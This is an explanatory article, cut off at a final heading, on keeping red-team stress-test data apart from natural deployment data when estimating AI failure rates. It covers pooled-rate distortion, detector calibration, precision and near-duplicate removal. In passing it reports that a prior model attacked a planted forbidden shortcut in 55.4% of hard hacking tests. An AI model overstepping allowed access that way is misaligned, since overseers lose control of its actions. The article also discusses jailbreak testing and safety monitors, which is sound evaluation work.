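# Keeping stress-test data separate from deployment data when estimating how often an AI system fails

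## Two kinds of data and the question each can answer

An AI system fails when its output breaks a standard its developer has set. For example, a chat assistant might write harassing text or claim to have run a web search that it never ran. Developers look for such failures before and after they release a system, using two kinds of data. Stress-test data are inputs that someone wrote, searched for or selected because they are likely to make the system fail. Researchers also call them adversarial or probe data, and producing them is often called red teaming. Natural data are inputs as they arrive in deployment, in their actual proportions.

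A developer can use stress tests to find out whether and how a system can fail, but needs natural data to find out how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, between stress-testing a model in rare situations and estimating how often it will misbehave once people use it. They add that evaluations across the industry generally use the same prompts for both, which evaluators have picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

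Red teaming used to be mostly qualitative, with testers reporting the weaknesses they had found. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes its growing use to produce numbers, often an "attack success rate". This rate is easy to confuse with the failure rate in deployment because both are percentages of failures.

### A running example

A base rate is the share of natural inputs on which a system fails, for a stated unit, population and period. If an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations in a month and fails in 200 of them, its base rate is 0.02%, or one conversation in 5,000. Here the unit is a conversation, the population is everyone who uses the assistant, and the period is a month. Counting replies or users instead of conversations would give a different number.

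The developer does not know that 200 of the million conversations went wrong, or which ones. Checking them all would cost too much, so it draws a uniform random sample of 100,000, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection, and finds about 20 failures. The count varies by chance, and roughly 95 out of 100 such samples would contain between 12 and 28 failures. But the estimates from such samples average out to the true failure rate, and larger samples tend to give closer estimates.

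Meanwhile a red team puts together 10,000 stress-test prompts, and the assistant fails on 2,000 of them, which is 20%.

Both figures are correct, although one is a thousand times the other. The developer can use the 0.02% deployment rate to work out how many bad conversations to expect next month. The 20% stress-test rate can't be used for that, but it does show that the assistant has weaknesses, and the engineers now have 2,000 examples to study.

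### The same model under two distributions

A little notation makes it clear why the figures differ. Write f(x) for the probability that the model fails on input x. It is a probability because the same prompt can produce a good answer on one occasion and a bad one on the next. Write P for the distribution of natural inputs, so that P(x) is the share of deployment traffic that input x makes up, and Q for the distribution of stress-test inputs. Then

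failure rate under P = Σ P(x) · f(x) = 0.02%

failure rate under Q = Σ Q(x) · f(x) = 20%

The sums run over all possible inputs. The model enters only through f, which is the same in both lines, so the difference between 0.02% and 20% comes entirely from the weights that P and Q give each input. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) set up the problem in nearly these terms for simulated cars and a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright. Their P was the distribution of starting conditions in the environment, and their Q was a distribution chosen by the tester.

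Suppose, to simplify, that inputs are either hard or ordinary, and that the assistant fails on 20% of the hard ones and never on the ordinary ones. If the stress test consists entirely of hard inputs, the failure rate under Q is 20%, as in the running example. If hard inputs make up 0.1% of natural traffic, the failure rate under P is 0.1% × 20% = 0.02%, which also matches the example.

The stress test would still show a 20% failure rate, and the natural rate would still be about 0.02%, if hard inputs made up only 0.05% of traffic and the assistant also failed on 0.01% of ordinary inputs. But half of the real failures would then happen on kinds of input the red team never tried. If hard inputs made up 1% of traffic, the same stress-test result would go with a natural rate of at least 0.2%. A developer who knows only the stress-test result cannot tell which of these cases applies.

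P depends on the people who use the system, while the tester chooses Q. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* accordingly defines an attack's success probability relative to a chosen distribution of harmful prompts and a set of conditions on the attacker. Changing either one changes the quantity being estimated. The conditions can have a large effect. In the chapter's example, a prompt that works 1% of the time on a single attempt has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Another red team using different prompts or more attempts could therefore have reported 5% or 60% for the same assistant in the running example.

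### What the gap looks like in practice

OpenAI has published both kinds of figure for the same models. Its stress-test sets, which it calls Challenging Prompts or Production Benchmarks, consist of real conversations from production that it selected because earlier models handled them badly. The natural figures come from samples of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. For the model GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues give these rates, where a turn is one reply by the assistant:

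| Type of failure | Production, per 100,000 turns | Production, in per cent | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 0.110% | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 0.063% | 21.0% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 0.014% | 16.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.011% | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.005% | 0.0% |

A developer can't estimate the natural rate by dividing the stress-test rate by a constant, because the ratio between them varies by type of failure. It is about 60 for sexual content, 330 for harassment and over 1,200 for violence. The ranking also changes. Sexual content is the most common of these failures in production, but on Challenging Prompts the model fails more often on both harassment and violence.

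In the last two rows, the stress test produced no failures even though the model was failing in production. A plausible explanation is that the prompts reflect where *earlier* models went wrong. A developer can fix those weak points and leave others, which ordinary users then run into. One failure in a stress test proves that the system can fail, but finding none is only weak evidence that it cannot, and how weak depends on what the testers tried and how many times.

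OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, describes a test in which the model faced extremely hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, since the test involved two planted services and one unusual kind of task. Small evaluations also leave wide margins of error, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out what this means when failures are rare.

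A stress-test set can also target a particular model. For one of the jailbreak tests in the same document (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to drop its safety rules), OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models refused less often than Astra did, which OpenAI describes as expected. This test is a good way to check that old weaknesses have been fixed, but it favors the new model when used to compare it with older ones.

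Natural data can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the research by Williams and colleagues, gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million will probably not contain it. If the failure is serious, someone has to search for it deliberately, so OpenAI presents its sampling of ordinary traffic as a complement to red teaming rather than a replacement.

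### Attackers belong to natural data

Whether an item is natural or stress-test data depends on how it got into the dataset, not on whether it is an attack. Real people try to jailbreak deployed assistants every day, and their prompts are natural data. A jailbreak that a red-teamer writes and adds to a test set counts under Q. If users copy the same text from a forum and send it to the assistant, each such conversation counts once under P.

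Removing attackers from the natural sample would bias the estimated base rate, probably downwards, because their conversations are more likely than most to end in a failure. Adding extra attacks to make the sample more realistic would bias it upwards. A uniform sample includes attackers in the right proportion, even if nobody knows what that proportion is.

Hardly anyone outside the companies knows how much of the use of their AI systems is malicious. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), a paper on detecting abuse of AI services, assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of transactions on a platform are malicious. It attributes the lack of data to providers having good reasons to keep labelled attacks private, since publishing them would reveal how much got through and show attackers what the detectors look for. In the running example, the assumed range would mean 100 to 50,000 malicious conversations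 a month.

A sample can also exclude attackers unintentionally. Williams and colleagues did not filter them out, but for privacy and technical reasons their ChatGPT sample covers only users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and leaves out temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. The sample therefore misses any attacker who opts out of data sharing. The researchers say their rates best describe the filtered traffic.

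### Graders, failure detectors and calibration

So far the example has assumed a grader, a person or model that labels each output as a failure or not. The grader labels all 110,000 outputs, 100,000 from the natural sample and 10,000 from the stress test. At that scale the grader is usually a model. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each type of failure.

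Graders make mistakes. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model appears to fail on 13.2% of the Challenging Prompts about hate, up from 5.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies permit. For now, the running example has a perfect grader.

A failure detector is a model that gives each input or output a probability of being a failure. It might give 0.1% to a conversation about bread and 90% to one where the assistant helps a user threaten a neighbour. Developers use detectors differently from graders. They treat the grader's label as the right answer, or the closest thing they have to one, and train the detector to predict that label, usually with little enough computing power to run on all traffic. OpenAI uses something similar. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the GPT-5.6 models run with classifiers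 that monitor their internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) and can stop an unsafe reply while the model is still writing it.

For a detector's probabilities to mean what they appear to mean, they need calibration, which is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector gives a score of 10% to 1,000 conversations, about 100 of them should turn out to be failures. (Williams and colleagues use "rate calibration" for something else, the closeness of a forecast failure rate to the rate they later observed.)

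### Why developers enrich their data

Natural data give the right base rate but contain too few failures to train the detector on. The developer in the running example has only 20 failures and must set some aside for testing. If it used 15 for training and 5 for testing, the detector could learn a few accidental features of those 15 conversations, and the test would be unlikely to reveal it.

Collecting more failures from natural data is slow. To find 2,000, the developer would have to grade 10,000,000 conversations, which is ten months of traffic and 5,000 gradings per failure. The stress test found 2,000 failures in 10,000 gradings, or five per failure. Making failures more common in a dataset than they are in natural data is called enrichment. The stress-test set has a failure rate of 20%, compared with a base rate of 0.02%, so it is enriched a thousandfold.

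Uesato and colleagues had the same problem in 2018. After 300,000 episodes of training, their humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes would have produced about three falls, too few to train a model to predict them. They instead trained the predictor on earlier versions of the humanoid, which fell more often. Using it, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The method assumes, as they acknowledge, that the earlier versions fail in ways related to those of the final one.

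Whether 2,000 failures are enough for a detector depends on the detector and on the failures. The best evidence concerns activation probes, small failure detectors that read a model's internal activations. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the training data for these probes are almost always synthetic, so enrichment is normal practice in that field. The study measured how probes improve as the training set grows from 10 to 590 examples from each of four generating models, so 2,000 is not a small number by its standards. But it also found that the amount of data a probe needs depends on coverage rather than difficulty, so the number of failures is not enough to go on. If most of the 2,000 are variations on one trick that the red team happened to be good at, the detector may learn to recognise that trick and miss the failures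 that ordinary users come across.

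## How mixing distorts failure rates and risk scores

If the developer in the running example pooled the 20 failures in 100,000 natural conversations with the 2,000 failures in 10,000 stress-test prompts, the overall failure rate would be 2,020 / 110,000 = 1.84%. That is about 92 times the true base rate of 0.02%.

### The pooled rate depends on the size of each set

Write n_P for the number of natural items and n_Q for the number of stress-test items, and r_P and r_Q for the failure rates in each. Then

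pooled rate = (n_P · r_P + n_Q · r_Q) / (n_P + n_Q)

The pooled rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each set's share of the table. In the example, the stress test makes up one eleventh of the table, so the pooled rate is 1/11 × 20% + 10/11 × 0.02% = 1.84%.

The weights depend on how many conversations the developer graded and how many prompts the red team wrote, not on how people use the assistant. If the red team had written 1,000 prompts with the same 20% failure rate, the pooled rate would have been 0.22%. With 50,000 prompts, it would have been 6.7%. By changing the set sizes, the developer could get almost any figure between 0.02% and 20% from the same model and the same users.

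The pooled rate also barely changes when the natural rate in deployment changes, because 99% of the failures in the table come from the stress test. If the natural rate doubled and the deployment sample contained 40 failures instead of 20, the pooled rate would rise from 1.84% to 1.85%.

### Pooled trends can point the wrong way

A developer might accept that the level is wrong and still hope to use the pooled rate to compare one version of the assistant with the next. That doesn't work either, as these three possible outcomes of retraining show:

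| | Natural failures (of 100,000) | Stress-test failures | Pooled rate | Change for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 1.84% | |
| Only the stress-test rate falls | 20 | 200 of 10,000 | 0.20% | None |
| Stress-test rate falls, natural rate rises | 100 | 200 of 10,000 | 0.27% | Five times as many failures |
| Both rates fall by a quarter, stress test doubles in size | 15 | 3,000 of 20,000 | 2.51% | A quarter fewer failures |

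If retraining cuts stress-test failures from 2,000 to 200, the pooled rate falls ninefold even if users encounter as many failures as before. This could happen if the model learned to refuse the red team's favourite phrasings while the failures in ordinary use had other causes. If retraining also introduced a new weakness that made the assistant fail five times as often in ordinary use, the pooled rate would still fall by 85%.

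The last row is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The assistant improved on both kinds of data, but the pooled failure rate rose because the red team had added more attacks, which made stress tests a larger share of the total. Red teams do add attacks between releases, so a better model can realistically look worse than its predecessor.

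### Why a detector trained on enriched data overstates risk

Mixing causes a similar problem for failure detectors. Suppose the developer trains one on a balanced set of 2,000 failures and 2,000 successes. Suppose also that the detector has no useful information and must give every conversation the same score. The score that minimises its training error is 50%, the share of failures in the training set. If the developer then ran the detector on a month of traffic and added up the scores, the forecast would be 500,000 failures instead of 200.

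A good detector starts from the same 50% and moves up or down according to the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to follow in odds:

odds of failure given the evidence = starting odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times as common it is among failures as among successes. For example, threats might be nine times as common in failed conversations. In the balanced set, the starting odds of failure are 1 to 1, so a threat raises them to 9 to 1, and the detector's score is 90%. In natural traffic, the starting odds are 1 to 4,999, so the same evidence raises them to only 9 to 4,999, or a risk of 0.18%. A score of 99% from this detector would correspond to a real risk of about 1.9% in natural traffic.

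Training on the pooled table of 110,000 would reduce the error, but the odds would still be about 94 times too high, down from 4,999 times.

This arithmetic assumes that the failures and successes in the training set each resemble those in traffic, and that only their proportions differ. When that is true, a formula called prior correction can undo the shift, but it often isn't true of stress-test data.

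### The same detector is right less often when failures are rare

Many developers don't use the scores directly. They set a threshold and raise an alarm on everything above it, and they want to know how many of the alarms will be right. This share is called precision, or positive predictive value. It depends on the detector's sensitivity s (the share of failures that set off an alarm), its false-positive rate a (the share of successes that do), and the base rate π:

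precision = π · s / (π · s + (1 − π) · a)

In a month of the running example, a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 190 of the 200 failures. It would also flag 1% of the 999,800 good conversations, raising 9,998 false alarms. Only 190 of the 10,188 alarms, or 1.9%, would be correct.

| Share of failures in the data | Precision | False alarms per failure caught |
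|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced set) | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| 20% (stress test) | 96.0% | 0.04 |
| 1.84% (pooled table) | 64.0% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 49.0% | 1 |
| 0.02% (natural traffic) | 1.9% | 53 |

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.019%, or about one in 5,000 good conversations, for half of the alarms in natural traffic to be right. A balanced test set with 2,000 good conversations is too small to show whether a detector meets that standard, because a detector that did would produce fewer than 0.5 false alarms on average.

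*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested the formula by running one detector on three pools of data, in which the share of true cases was 100%, 82% and 10.5%. Precision averaged 95.5% on the first two pools but was 18.3% on the third, so it was not a fixed property of the detector. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third pool, based on that pool's share of true cases and the detector's sensitivity on it.

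Language models used as detectors have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined models that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine. At a base rate of 2%, which is a rough estimate, only 4.0% of the alarms from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be correct. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of bad references but flagged so many good ones that their precision would be below 3%.

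When the base rate changes, comparisons between detectors remain more reliable than their precision figures. As *HALLMARK* points out, the ranking of detectors by precision depends only on the ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate, s / a, which doesn't involve π. But developers benefit from this only if they check that ratio. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, a combination of several detectors had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that monitor language models, accounts for the base rate by computing precision at a stated value instead of at the share of bad cases in its own data.

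### A precision guarantee for robots

Recent work on robots shows how the failure share can affect even a formal guarantee. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained an activation probe to raise an alarm before the robot fails. They chose the alarm threshold using a calibration set, a group of labelled episodes kept out of training. Their method gives 90% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most α and that the share of failures caught in time is at least β. If the data can't support both limits, the method returns no threshold.

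The researchers then turned these limits into a lower bound on precision:

precision ≥ π · β / (π · β + (1 − π) · α)

The developer chooses α and β, but π, the share of episodes that fail, has to come from data. The researchers took it from the calibration set, where about 58% of episodes were failures (92 to 120 failures among 158 to 209 episodes, depending on the run). With α at 20% and β at 35%, the guaranteed precision was 70.7%, and on average nearly 90% of alarms on familiar tasks were correct. For a robot that fails in 1% of episodes, the guaranteed precision at the same α and β would be only 1.7%.

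The simulated robot failed in 1,258 of 2,180 episodes on the benchmark behind these figures because the tests were hard. On another benchmark it rarely failed, so the researchers obstructed the camera's view in half of the episodes to get enough failures. This is a sensible way to train a probe, but the share of failures in the data can't be used to predict how often a working robot will fail.

Podolinsky and colleagues also checked the bound on tasks that were new to the probe, where the failure share could differ a lot from the calibration set's. The bound held in every run with α at 30% or below, but in only 8 of 10 runs at 40% and 7 of 10 at 50%. When they recomputed it with the new tasks' own failure share, it held in all 10 runs at 40% but in only 6 at 50%, down from 7. A correct π was not enough at 50% because the false-positive rate had exceeded its limit in 6 of those 10 runs. The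 researchers suggest updating π with a moving average during deployment, which would require someone to keep labelling natural episodes.

### Why AUC does not show the damage

Researchers often judge detectors by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every failure scores higher than every success.

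AUC compares one failure with one success, so it doesn't matter how many of each the data contain. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change if every score of 90% became 0.18% and every score of 99% became 1.9%. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUC while its probabilities are thousands of times too high and nearly all its alarms are false.

The clearest demonstration comes from medicine, where researchers often balance their training data because the disease they want to predict is rare. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of doing this. Random undersampling discards healthy patients until the two groups are the same size, random oversampling duplicates sick patients, and SMOTE creates artificial sick patients by interpolating between real ones.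 The researchers fitted logistic regression, a standard model for estimating probabilities, to the original data and to each balanced version.

Their real data came from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had cancer. The models predicted cancer from age, tumour size and the number of small growths in the tumour. The researchers trained the models on 2,695 patients and tested them on the remaining 674, leaving the test set unbalanced. AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 whichever training set they used. They measured calibration with the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to the predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) to make the predictions right on average. The ideal is 0, and a negative value means that the model overstates risk. The intercept was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with balancing, so the models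 trained on balanced data put the odds of cancer about four times too high.

They also ran simulations covering 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and a disease rate of 30%, 10% or 1%. Each scenario had 2,000 runs and a test set of 100,000. Balancing never improved the median AUC. The calibration results were much worse for rare diseases:

| Share of patients with the disease | Median intercept after balancing | Log-odds of that share |
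|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.85 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.20 |
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.60 |

The last column shows the intercept expected if a model had simply learned that half of all patients are sick, and the results are close to it. For the running example's base rate of 0.02%, the expected intercept is −8.5. The study did not test base rates below 1%, but the researchers saw no reason for the problem to disappear there. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores after training, brought the intercepts back to almost zero.

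People balance their data partly because a model trained on rare events seldom gives a probability above 50%, so it misses most cases at that threshold. In the ovarian study, the unbalanced models found only about 30% of the cancers at a threshold of 50%. Balancing raised this to around 70% but also produced more false alarms. Lowering the unbalanced models' threshold to 19.2%, the cancer rate in the training data, had about the same effect without changing the predicted probabilities.

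Stress tests produce new failures, so adding them to the training data can still improve a detector that would otherwise have had 15 examples to learn from. The three methods only rearrange or interpolate patients already in the data, so it is unsurprising that they didn't improve the ranking. But adding stress-test failures would affect the detector's probabilities in the same way as those methods did.

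Later studies have found the same pattern in other models, with some exceptions. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published clinical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing changed AUC by a median of 0.01 or less. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people in the data, undersampling left AUC at 0.83 but moved the calibration intercept from −0.20 to −3.42, which makes the predicted odds about 30 times too high. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of the oversampling method SMOTE, found worse calibration after oversampling in 9 of 14 comparative studies.

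How much balancing distorts predicted risks depends on the method. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested models built from many decision trees on five public datasets. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 5.2 percentage points without balancing, 6.1 with SMOTE and 18.6 with undersampling. F1, a popular score that combines precision and sensitivity, rose with both methods, so a researcher who looked only at F1 would have concluded that balancing helped. On the dataset with the rarest outcome, undersampling increased the gap from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Liu attributes most of this increase to undersampling leaving only about 50 training examples. However, the comparison model that supports this explanation was also trained on balanced data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of balance.

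### How pooling can inflate AUC

AUC is unaffected by the share of failures only if the failures and successes themselves stay the same. Pooling two sources with different failure rates changes the comparison between failures and successes, because an item's source then helps predict its label. In the running example, a "detector" that gave every stress-test prompt a high score and every natural conversation a low score would have an AUC of 0.96 on the pooled table. It would be useless in deployment, where every conversation is natural and would get the same low score.

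Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found this effect in chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with images from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

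To check the cause, the researchers built training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. A tenfold difference in pneumonia rate between the hospitals raised the AUC on pooled data, but the gain did not carry over to a third hospital.

Detectors for malicious prompts show a similar gap. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained activation probes on 18 collections of prompts, several of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. AUC was 0.996 on test prompts from the same collections, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time and tested on it. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's collection with 96.6% accuracy, so the probes could have used the collection as a shortcut to the label. Some of the drop may reflect unfamiliar kinds of attack, since a gap remained for collections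 that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. A developer can run the same checks, by computing AUC within each source or holding one source out, but only if the dataset records each item's source.

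## Collecting and storing the data so that the sources stay separable

A developer has to record the source of each item when it enters the dataset, because the source can rarely be determined from the text later. For example, a jailbreak looks the same whether a customer or a red-teamer typed it. The steps below are in the order the developer in the running example would take them.

### Define the population and period

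The developer first writes down that the base rate will cover all customer conversations in one calendar month, with each conversation counted once. Only those conversations are eligible for the sample.

Williams and colleagues gave every eligible user turn the same chance of selection, which produces a failure rate per turn. A developer who wants a rate per conversation can't sample that way without correcting for conversation length. Suppose 900,000 of the month's conversations have 2 turns each and 100,000 have 22. The long ones make up 10% of conversations but 55% of turns, so they would be overrepresented in a sample of turns. The developer could detect the mistake by comparing average conversation length, which is 4 turns in the full logs and 13 in the sample.

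Without a fixed period, the developer can choose the weeks in which the model looks best, perhaps without meaning to. If moving the window by a week changes the rate, that is a warning sign. This is a concern at OpenAI, where the typical failure rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that variation. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues chose the window in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release.

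### Draw a uniform random sample

Next, the developer gives each of the 1,000,000 conversations a 10% chance of selection. One way is to compute a random-looking number from each conversation's ID and keep the conversations whose numbers fall in the lowest tenth of the possible range. The content of a conversation then doesn't affect whether it is selected, and a colleague can repeat the draw and get the same sample.

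The first 100,000 conversations of the month would be easier to collect, but they would cover only about three days. Conversations that engineers had saved for debugging would be worse, since engineers mostly save failures. The developer can catch both problems by comparing the sample with the full logs on features known for every conversation, such as date, language and length. If 20% of all conversations are in Spanish, a uniform sample of 100,000 will usually be within a quarter of a percentage point of that. A larger gap suggests that the sample wasn't drawn uniformly. A close match is weaker evidence that it was, because the sample could still be skewed in ways nobody checked.

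### Record the source and selection probability

Each item needs a record that travels with it. For three items in the running example, the records might look like this:

| Field | Sampled conversation | Red-team prompt | Conversation a user reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Customer traffic | Red team | Customer traffic |
| Why it is in the dataset | Uniform random draw | A tester wrote it | The assistant failed |
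| Selection probability | 0.10 | None | Unknown |
| Account type | Customer | Developer | Customer |
| Original it was adapted from | None | Prompt 312 | None |
| Model and grader versions | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Permitted use | Holdout | Training | Training |

The source and the reason for selection need separate fields because the first and third items both come from customers, but only the first item belongs in an estimate of the base rate. If the developer samples some kinds of conversation more heavily than others, it can use the selection probability to restore the natural proportions.

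Suppose an engineer adds 60 user-reported failures to the natural sample without marking them. The count rises from 20 to 80, and the estimated failure rate quadruples to 0.08%. The team would see a jump even though neither the model nor the traffic had changed. Reading the conversations wouldn't show the team which ones to remove, because the added ones are real customer conversations too.

The version fields matter when the developer compares results over time. OpenAI changed its graders after releasing GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute that model's Challenging Prompts rates before comparing them with later ones. They also found that someone had copied one production rate into their registered analysis as 74 failures per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, which made their forecasting method look better. Calculating rates directly from the stored records removes the need to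 copy them.

### Tag the developer's own accounts and keep the attackers

Red-teamers often use the ordinary product, so their prompts end up in its logs. If the red team in the running example sent its 10,000 prompts this way, the month's logs would contain 1,010,000 conversations and 2,200 failures. The measured base rate would be 0.22%, about 11 times the true rate. The failures would cluster in a handful of accounts, and the rate would drop as soon as the red team finished.

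The developer should therefore tag the accounts of its employees, contractors and automated tests, and leave them out when it draws the natural sample. OpenAI excluded employee traffic from its ChatGPT samples, for example. Tagging this traffic is safer than deleting it because it can be natural data for another population. When Williams and colleagues studied how models behave inside OpenAI, they used about 120,000 sessions in which employees worked with Codex, the company's coding agent.

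Conversations with customers who attack the system belong in the deployment data, but they can disappear from the logs before anyone draws a sample. Suppose 80 of the month's 200 failures come from accounts that the abuse team bans, and that banning an account deletes its history. A 10% sample of what remains would find about 12 failures instead of 20. To detect this, the developer can check whether the sample includes about 10% of the conversations from accounts it later banned. It can prevent the problem by sampling conversations as they arrive, before any moderation.

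Outside researchers who test the assistant from ordinary accounts are harder to identify. Their conversations are part of the traffic, so they stay in the deployment data unless the population definition excludes them.

### Remove near-duplicates across sets

If almost the same prompt appears in training and testing, a detector can pass the test by memorizing the prompt. The overlap can be large. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One test placed attack requests inside very long prompts full of computer code. Of the 2,147 prompts made for this test, 1,711 contained requests that matched the training data, so the researchers removed them and kept 436.

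Kramár and colleagues could delete items from the test set because a set of attacks has no natural proportions to preserve. Deleting items from a natural holdout would change its proportions. If 8 of the holdout's 20 failures came from a jailbreak that users had copied from a forum, and the red team's set contained the same text, deleting the 8 would cut the measured base rate from 0.02% to 0.012%. The developer should delete the red team's copy from the training data instead. It should also leave duplicates within the natural sample alone, since each one is a separate conversation.

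Searching for similar wording will miss some duplicates, especially when a model has rewritten one prompt in several styles. The record of which original each item came from lets the developer keep all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split. Kramár and colleagues made one test set by applying a list of known jailbreaks to short attacks taken only from their test data.

A developer who suspects that duplicates remain can split the test results by similarity to the training data. If the detector catches nearly all the failures that closely match a training example but few of the others, the overall result mostly reflects memorization.

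### Freeze a natural holdout

A holdout is a set of data that the developer keeps for final measurement and never uses for training or choosing a threshold. To freeze it, the developer fixes the list of items, restricts access and logs every use.

In the running example, the developer could reserve the whole graded sample of 100,000 conversations. Its 20 failures would add little to training next to the 2,000 from the stress test, but they are the only direct evidence of the base rate. To set a threshold, the developer can draw another random sample and leave it ungraded. About 0.02% of those conversations are failures, so the share that sets off an alarm is very close to the false-positive rate, provided that rate is well above 0.02%.

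If a developer uses the holdout to choose between detectors, it no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen detector's sensitivity, even if no detector trained on it. If 100 equally good detectors each have an independent 80% chance of catching any given failure, the chance that at least one of them catches all 20 failures in the holdout is 69%. A developer who picked that detector would report a sensitivity of 100%, but should expect it to catch about 80% of the failures in the next natural sample.

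Kramár and colleagues trained each of their main probe designs 100 times from different random starting points, then chose one version of each using validation data, which is kept separate from the test data. For one design, the chosen version had a test error of 2.5%, while the lowest test error of any version was 1.7%. Choosing by test error would have made the reported error about a third lower, with no way to tell how much of the improvement was luck.

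They were less strict in an automated search for new probe designs, which used feedback from some of the long prompts that the main experiments reserved for testing. The researchers doubt that this affected the results much, because the designs also did well on another model and other data. That is reassuring about the designs, but it doesn't measure how much the search improved their scores on the long prompts.

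### Real conversations kept because a model failed

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts look like natural data because they come from real users, but the way OpenAI selected them makes them stress-test data.

OpenAI has become clearer about how its test conversations differ from production traffic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the conversations "representative of production data" and then explains that the set is designed to be more challenging. A reader could easily conclude from the first description that the failure rates apply to production. OpenAI warns in its document for GPT-5.4 that the failure rates do not represent average production traffic. For GPT-5.5, it reports separate evaluations with "Challenging Prompts" and "Representative Prompts".

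A set like this can also make a model appear to improve when nothing has changed. In the simple version of the running example, 1,000 of the month's conversations are hard, and the assistant has a 20% chance of failing on each. Suppose it fails on 200, and the developer finds them all and keeps them as a test set. The recorded failure rate on this set is 100%, because only failures were included. If the developer runs the same model on the set again, it will fail on about 40 of the 200, or 20%, which looks like a fivefold improvement.

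The 200 conversations were no harder than the 800 left out. The assistant just happened to fail on them the first time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the notation of the first section, a conversation enters the set with a probability proportional to P(x) · f(x), so the expected result of a rerun is

failure rate on a rerun = Σ P(x) · f(x)² / Σ P(x) · f(x)

The less consistent the failures are, the larger the apparent improvement. If 100 conversations always failed and another 500 failed 20% of the time, there would again be 200 failures in the month. Rerunning those 200 conversations would produce failures in all 100 from the first group and about 20 of the 100 from the second, a rate of about 60%. The rerun would also give 100% only if every selected conversation failed every time.

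The developer can avoid this error by discarding the outputs that led to selection and generating new outputs from both the old and new models. OpenAI likewise compares each new model's scores with those of the latest versions of older models in its tables.

Rerunning both models on a test set made from the old model's failures still favors the new model, for the same reason that the jailbreak tests aimed at earlier GPT models did. Suppose each model fails on 20% of 1,000 conversations a month, but on different topics. Users see 200 failures a month from either model. The test set contains only the topic the old model fails on, so on a rerun the old model fails on about 20% of the set and the new model on none. Adding the new model's failures would make the set more balanced.

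### How Google built the data for its Gemini probes

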